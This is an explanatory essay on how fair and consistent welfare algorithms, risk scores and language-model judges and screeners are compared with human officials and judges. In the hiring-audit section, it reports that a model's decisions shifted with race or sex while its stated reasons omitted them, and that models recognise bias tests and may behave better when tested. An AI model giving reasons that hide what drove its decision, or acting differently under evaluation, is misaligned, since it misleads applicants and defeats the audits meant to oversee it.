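A worker considered every case in these child protection offices, but Australia's Robodebt scheme removed that step for many benefit claimants. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the claimant couldn't explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

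Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it counts A$1,000 for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculates that the government overpaid her. Someone with a steady wage would have no false debt, so the error fell on people with irregular work, such as students and casual workers.

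The averaging rule could produce a false debt even from accurate tax data. It also broke the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they usually asked employers for payslips first. Robodebt left claimants to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. It also raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. Robodebt was unjust even though it was free of prejudice and treated identical records the same way, two qualities that people hope for in a machine.

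In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, prejudice was part of the system. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but were not shown why a score was high. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

The model only chose whom to examine. The consequences were ruinous because of how officials and the highest administrative court interpreted the law until 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Staff also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, and refused payment plans to people they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent. Some officials discriminated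 without using the model, so replacing it with them would not have protected foreign parents. After suspicions arose about a number of Ghanaian applicants, these officials pulled the records of every applicant with Ghanaian nationality.

Rotterdam's system harmed people less visibly. According to *rotterdam risk score*, an online project about the system, the city scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and its training data, found that the model used people's mental health history, relationships and languages. Women and people with weak Dutch tended to get higher scores. The model had learned from earlier investigations, and some of its inputs were caseworkers' impressions, for example of a person's appearance. Both could easily contain the prejudices that an algorithm is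 supposed to remove.

Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. None of the three governments published a comparable measure of how often staff wrongly suspected each group. We can conclude that these systems were unfair, but without that measure we can't tell how much fairer or less fair the staff would have been.

### Smart Check against Amsterdam's caseworkers

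Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it designed Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. It consulted experts, ran bias tests and asked people the system would affect for their views, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

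Smart Check combined 15 facts about an application into a score and flagged anyone above 0.56. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims among the model's data. The model did not use gender, nationality or ethnic background. Officials investigated those flagged, and could demand bank statements or visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports analysed Smart Check's results in 2025, using figures the city calculated at its request.

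The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of each group. The original model did not meet this standard, as the table's comparison of Dutch citizens with others shows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
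| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Yet its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, so by that standard it was biased against the Dutch. The same conflict appeared in the COMPAS dispute. It arises here because investigators judged that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Some of that difference may reflect prejudice, since the investigators' opinions were used as the correct answers.

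The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not counted for more, and the rest counted for less. The city then compared the original and corrected models against its caseworkers, and later used the corrected model on all incoming applications for three months in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to face a wrongful investigation or flag.

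| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as likely as Western | Apparently men |
| Corrected model, past applications | Western and non-Western almost equal | Apparently men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The caseworkers were biased against Dutch applicants, the opposite of what many people would expect from the Dutch childcare scandal. A non-Dutch applicant who preferred the original model to escape prejudiced staff would have made a mistake, because that model was biased against foreigners. The correction removed most of this bias on past applications, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents. In the live pilot, the corrected model was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers had been.

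Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the cases the city used to train the model needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. This mismatch probably made the model flag too many people, which a higher cutoff could have fixed, but it does not explain why the errors shifted towards Dutch applicants and women.

The pilot led to more investigations, and about the same share of them found something as under the caseworkers. More people must have faced investigations that found nothing. This counts against the algorithm for applicants in general, but it doesn't show which groups would have been better off with the caseworkers, because the model replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot and the two couldn't be compared over the same period. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. It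 abandoned Smart Check in November 2023.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The model flags risky requests, and an employee decides whether to pay. The employee doesn't see a score or know whether the model or a random check selected the case, which should stop the model from influencing the decision.

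DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness for the year to March 2025. The table shows, relative to a comparison group, how likely the model was to flag each group and how likely its flags were to be right. A flag counts as right if the employee refused payment.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
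| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were correct little more than half as often, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as the 35 to 44 group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. Flags on non-UK nationals were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, so the model would fail Amsterdam's standard.

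DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", though it promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. It was not worried about couples, because the model flagged them less often than single people and those flags were less often right, which DWP counts as a consistent and therefore good result. That standard is strange, because a flag on a couple was right only a quarter as often as a flag on a single person. If more than about a fifth of the flags on single people were right, couples were wrongly flagged more often than single people, even though they were flagged less often overall. The harm is usually small, since the typical honest applicant who was flagged waited one extra day, but a day can matter to someone with no money.

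DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's objection that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

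The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it took no further action after DWP assured the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This assurance is weak evidence of fairness, because the original version of Smart Check also ignored nationality and still wrongly flagged more foreigners.

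DWP reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random checks. This shows that the model is useful, but not whether caseworkers choosing from the same requests would find more fraud or wrongly suspect fewer foreigners and older people. DWP could test this by having caseworkers select some requests and sending them, unlabelled, to the same employees who review the model's flags. Until it does, an honest 60-year-old has good reason to prefer random checks to the model, but no evidence on whether to prefer a caseworker to the model.

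## Language models as judges and screeners

The risk scores in the last two sections use fixed lists of facts. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a whole court file or job application and give reasons for its decision. It can consider things a risk score leaves out, such as why a defendant missed a hearing. But it can also be influenced by details that nobody meant it to use, such as an applicant's name.

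We can therefore learn little about language models from evidence about risk scores. A points table always scores the same facts the same way, but a language model's answer can change when someone rewords the instructions, the vendor releases a new version, or someone repeats the same request. An audit's findings apply only to the model the researchers tested and the way they used it.

### A war crimes appeal

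In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Some participants received an earlier ruling that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

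The researchers ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Earlier ruling supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Overturning it | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Overturning it | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

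GPT-4o and the students upheld the conviction more often when the earlier ruling supported it, and neither was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. The judges showed no sign of following the earlier ruling, but they were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant could not have discovered its influence by reading those reasons.

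The judges' leniency comes almost entirely from the top row, and only about ten judges received that version. GPT-4o also followed the law less closely than the headline result suggests. It upheld about three-quarters of convictions even when the earlier ruling supported overturning them, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold trial court decisions.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with several newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 repeats, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at one of two settings. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it received summaries of the longest documents. That seems doubtful, since those cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

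GPT-4o's answers did vary with the defendant's character when it was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

### A car accident

War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had already decided. A woman badly hurt in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such payments at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the outcome depended on which state's law applied. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

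GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy affected neither's answers this time, so the judges' leniency in the war crimes appeal may not be typical.

The 52% figure probably overstates how often the judges were wrong. South Dakota's test lists several factors, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allows only one answer. The judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's strict rule and 45% under South Dakota's looser test, averaged across the versions of the case. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Many seem to have avoided the cap, since 31% of them applied it, while the expected answers required it in 46% of their cases.

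Among the other models tested, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and the older GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 scored only 50% because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

### Whether following the rules makes a better judge

One reading of these experiments is that the best models provide the consistency and impartiality that human courts lack. An accident victim's compensation should not depend on which judge she gets, and the law should apply equally to a man who insults the tribunal and one who apologises. In the war crimes appeal, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the experiment cannot show how much of the judges' leniency came from compassion and how much from national prejudice.

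The other reading is that judges rightly depart from rules when the rules produce injustice. Kansas's cap is a good example. The state's Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutional in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment. The judges who had avoided the cap defied the law as written, but they reached a result that the law soon required. A court staffed by GPT-5 would have applied the cap whenever the rules called for it, and might never have struck it down.

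Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading, partly because GPT-4o decided cases as the students did, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. But professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse than students at ignoring a defendant's charm.

A defendant may care less about which reading is right than about his own chances. He has reason to want a human judge if his legal case is weak but his story is moving, and the model if his case is strong but his manner is unpleasant.

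### Names on job applications

To measure discrimination in hiring, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black-sounding names lowered the contact rate in that study by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

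Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They used real job advertisements and asked each model whether to call each candidate. The table shows which candidates six of the models favoured, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear difference | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
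| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.37 | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear difference | No clear difference |

GPT-3.5, from 2023, was about as biased against Black applicants as the human recruiters. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names or men. With most of them, a Black applicant would have done at least as well as an equally qualified White one, an improvement on human recruiters. The women in earlier experiments who chose an algorithm to avoid a male evaluator would often have benefited from these models too, though men would have had reason to avoid several of them. The apparent change rests on a single model from 2023, so it might reflect GPT-3.5 in particular more than its generation.

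Racial and gender gaps can be much larger when the task is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models told not to discriminate hardly did so in simple tests. When the researchers added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

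The models' written reasons did not reveal this. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. A rejected man who asked why would have received a plausible answer about his skills. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex worked better than instructions, and cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in the open models where the researchers tried it.

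The most recent models look better, at least in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It changed only the names, and none of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as belonging to any group.

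This doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem Karvonen and Marks found, because the prompts were short and contained no company details. Models may also behave better than usual when they recognise a test. When asked what a set of otherwise identical applications was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of differing quality, and still found no clear bias.

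Not every audit finds that models favour women. Keita and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The models' estimates were on average 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Besides changing the name and pronouns, the researchers described the men in stereotypically masculine terms and the women in stereotypically feminine ones. When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. A woman could therefore be more likely than a man to get an interview but still receive a lower offer.

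Older applicants have more reason to worry about being screened by language models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two candidates, changing one candidate's name and graduation date. All ten chose that candidate less often when the date suggested an age over 45 rather than under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Human recruiters may not treat older applicants any better, since a review cited by Keita and colleagues found that recruiters discriminate against them at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

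### Neighbourhoods on mortgage applications

A model that treats names fairly may still respond to other signs of race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications, changing only the neighbourhood. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other used a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The model received the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

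Three of the four small open models refused applicants significantly more often when they appeared to be buying in minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to be buying in White neighbourhoods. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but tended to list more reasons for refusal in the minority version, giving those applicants more to fix before they could reapply.

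In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the same Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, more than any other model. Its bias therefore depends on the task and on how the prompt indicates race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a much larger study, with 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue used to indicate membership in the same group.

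The mortgage results don't show that human lenders would be fairer. Real lenders had refused every application in the sample, so it has no racial gap in human decisions to compare with the models'. Nationally, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of White applicants for ordinary home loans in 2023, and racial gaps remain after accounting for credit scores, income and debt. The researchers also tested only small models, and a bank using a larger or newer one might get different results.

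### The same file twice

A model would lose its main advantage over human judges if it answered the same question differently each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 legal questions 20 times each, with the randomness setting at its minimum. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tested OpenAI's o1 on 50 of the questions, and it changed its answer on 28% of them.

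A question counted toward these figures if even one of its 20 answers differed, so the figures don't mean that half of Gemini's answers were random. The questions were also hard. They came from appeals that judges had decided two to one, so a different panel might well have reached a different result. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found that it had weighed the arguments differently, but found no unsound analysis.

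All of those models date from 2024. GPT-5's 200 correct answers in the car accident case suggest that newer models can be very stable on an easier question, but don't show how it would handle cases that divide judges. A court could test this cheaply by giving the model each case 20 times. It couldn't test a judge the same way, because the judge would remember the earlier decisions.

Instability also makes audits harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues swapped a White name for a Black one, Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in about 15% of pairs, roughly 2,180 times in favour of the Black name and 1,460 times in favour of the White one. The name may have caused many of these changes, or the model may have been close to undecided and reacted to any small difference. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some models that select résumés reacted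 about as strongly to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes that signalled them. Losing a job because of a trivial edit is still unjust, but the cause is noise rather than discrimination.

Rewording the instructions does not always affect the results. Two paraphrases made no detectable difference to the racial comparison in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, though adding company details produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's test.

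The evidence on welfare is less encouraging. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether language models could decide which homeless people should get help first. The models' decisions were inconsistent when the files did not state a person's risk explicitly, and their rankings had little or no relation to the scoring systems officials use.

### One model in many offices

Even a consistent model can cause a problem if many offices use it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten million. If they all use the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people each time, all ten will reject one qualified applicant in five.

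Using different models may not fully solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, at least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 17.3% of cases, compared with about 1% if each decision had been a coin toss. Before the final stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, the models' figure was 5.6%.

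Much of this agreement is probably legitimate, because the fully trained models gave more weight to qualifications and so more often picked the same candidate as the weaker one. But 20.1% of the older candidates were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of equally qualified younger ones.

The best evidence from real employers concerns an earlier kind of algorithm, which scored applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, by contrast, companies rejected applicants almost independently of one another.

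Shared software also makes some errors easier to correct, since fixing one model can fix them everywhere. Until then, rejected applicants have to keep looking for an employer whose model treats them differently. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models. But applicants would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A welfare claimant usually has only one agency to apply to, so if its model makes a mistake about her, it may make the same mistake when she applies again.

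## What happens when a human keeps the final say

Most people want a human to have the final say when AI is used to make important decisions about them. American courts already use risk scores this way. So far this arrangement has seldom made decisions measurably fairer. In one large city, nine in ten judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than they would have by following it, though the rest did better.

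### The demand for a human

In a Johns Hopkins poll from June 2026, more than 70% of Americans wanted a right to a human in medical, legal, educational and government settings. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI in healthcare the same month, and their answers depended on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 26% would let AI translate for patients on its own, and another 52% would accept it with a final human review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

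That 5% is far below the 48% who found an algorithm acceptable for medical insurance decisions in the survey by Bosri and colleagues. One likely reason is that Pew offered human review as an option. Some people will tolerate an algorithm if the only alternative is a human working alone, but would rather have both.

Black and White Americans again gave nearly the same answers, with 39% and 40% open to AI playing some role in insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic and 65% of Asian Americans. Lower-income people were less open to AI than higher-income people for all eight tasks in the survey. This fits the finding that welfare claimants are warier of AI than other people.

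Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much human control people want. Participants read about officials who send out police patrols, admit students to schools or decide where refugees should live. Across four versions, the decision-maker was a human alone, an algorithm alone, a human who used the algorithm's assessment only as extra information, or a human who usually just relied on that assessment.

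Participants thought the procedure was fairest when the human used the algorithm as extra information, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They rated a human who usually went along with the algorithm about as fair as a human who did all the work. An agency could therefore keep much of the public's approval by employing someone who rarely disagrees with the software.

Some experiments do not favour the combination of human and algorithm. Participants in Fine and colleagues' experiment gave their highest ratings to judges who used no AI, and a study of public employees that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite found no significant difference between a human alone and a human with an algorithm. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment, beliefs about accuracy partly explained the ratings. Researchers can check whether the combination is actually more accurate.

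### One case in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. If an arrested person's case number was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the person's three risk scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on; otherwise, the judge decided without it. The judge could follow, change or ignore the recommendation, and also had other information about the case.

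The judge then either released the man on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. If the printout recommended cash bail, the man's chance of getting it was 52%, compared with 43% if his case number had been odd. The researchers later checked whether each defendant missed a hearing or faced a new criminal charge.

The table shows how often judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in Dane County and in the Utah trial described in the opening section. The "not shown" columns show how often they differed when the score could not have influenced the judges.

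| | Dane, not shown | Dane, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release without cash bail, judge set bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Score favoured something stricter, judge released without bail | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the Dane County judges followed the score 70% of the time. That figure isn't evidence that the score influenced them, because judges who never saw the recommendation agreed with it in 69.9% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement to 75.5%, so the score changed the decision in roughly one case in 18. Judges who saw the recommendation still disagreed with it more than four-fifths as often as those who didn't.

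Random assignment let the researchers get around the selective labels problem and test whether those changes were improvements. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Because cases were assigned at random, this number is about the same whether or not the judge sees the score. If judges with the score correctly release 620 of these 800 and judges without it release 600, judges with the score must have set 20 fewer unnecessary bails. The researchers can calculate that difference without knowing the total of 800.

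*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analysed 1,891 cases and found no significant difference in errors between judges with and without the score. This held for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for White and non-White, male and female defendants. The share of defendants given cash bail was also similar, at about 25% without the score and 26% with it, because the score made cash bail more likely for some defendants and less likely for others. The best rule the researchers found was to show judges the score only for defendants with many risk factors, but this would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point.

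As described earlier, following the advice every time in Dane County would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the null result there is less disappointing than it would be if the advice had been good. Judges who released people despite a recommendation for cash bail were protecting them from the table's strict recommendations.

In Utah, judges were stricter than the score. Among defendants for whom the score favoured release without cash bail, the share released that way rose from 20% to 28% when judges saw the score. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of defendants were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years when judges lacked the score, and 17% when they had it, a difference that could easily be chance. Imai and colleagues conclude that the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. But judges had the final say,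 and they still imposed cash bail on most defendants whom the score would have released without it.

### The few judges who improve on the algorithm

Averages across judges can hide large differences between them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places to adopt a pretrial score. They asked whether each judge's overrides made her decisions better or worse.

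They compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York, so a judge does worse than the algorithm only if she picks the wrong people to release, not because she is more lenient than its cutoff.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The other tenth outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covers only 62 judges, which makes the top tenth about six people.

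The city's law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the argument that they were pursuing some other goal. The result is also consistent with the one from Dane County, where judges could do better than the score just by being more lenient than the county's table.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

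The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after someone in a different case was arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

### Who benefits from overrides in Virginia

Sentencing in Virginia shows which groups gain and lose when judges may ignore a risk score. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to prison, though judges could refuse to grant them.

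Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), an earlier version, reported that people who scored just below the low-risk cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, so the total barely changed.

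Judges may simply have had little to learn from the score. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that its AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers built a machine-learning model with much more information, including race, and reached only 0.59. The people scored had all committed similar nonviolent offences, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Judges departed from the score in ways that varied with defendants' age, sex and race. The appendix compares people with the same risk score, recommended sentence under the guidelines and judge, and adjusts for a second risk estimate that takes race into account. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, women got sentences about 12% shorter than men, and Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others.

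Youth raises a person's predicted risk, but leniency towards the young is defensible. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. After courts adopted the score, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been about 15 points. Young defendants therefore had good reason to want a judge who could overrule the score.

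A Black defendant had less reason to want a judge to have the final say, at least if the score recommended an alternative to prison. Blame and youth don't explain his longer sentence, and the comparison already accounts for his recorded risk. But this doesn't show that introducing the score increased racial disparities, and the 2019 version found no evidence that they grew across the state, although it couldn't rule out a moderate increase. If judges had always followed the score, disparities might have increased slightly, because Black defendants had higher scores. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the score, partly because of those higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward White defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

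Another analysis of Virginia's drug, fraud and larceny cases is more favourable to the score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of over 50,000 convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho. It found that the recommendations narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences and made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These gains are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because they went to people recommended for leniency, while people with high scores got longer sentences.

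The two studies broadly agree on race. When the score recommended probation, judges rejected that recommendation more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar White offenders to get an alternative to incarceration, and they served about a month longer. The recommendations were the same for both groups, and the difference arose when judges decided whether to follow them.

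Ho also concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 26% when the judge jailed them instead. This is weak evidence, because judges may have jailed the people who seemed most likely to reoffend. If so, the higher rate would be a sign that some overrides were perceptive.

### Rubber stamps and ignored advice

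Critics of human review fear that officials will either approve whatever the software produces, which researchers call automation bias, or disregard its good advice.

There is little sign of complacency among judges. Besides the many overrides in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia the score's influence declined over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it. Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing score introduced in 2020, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews. The summary attributes this largely to how the courts were organised, rather than to distrust of technology.

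Judges seem to defer when it protects them. In Kentucky, bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) points out that the risk predictions hadn't changed, so judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. A plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on official advice can share the blame if it goes wrong.

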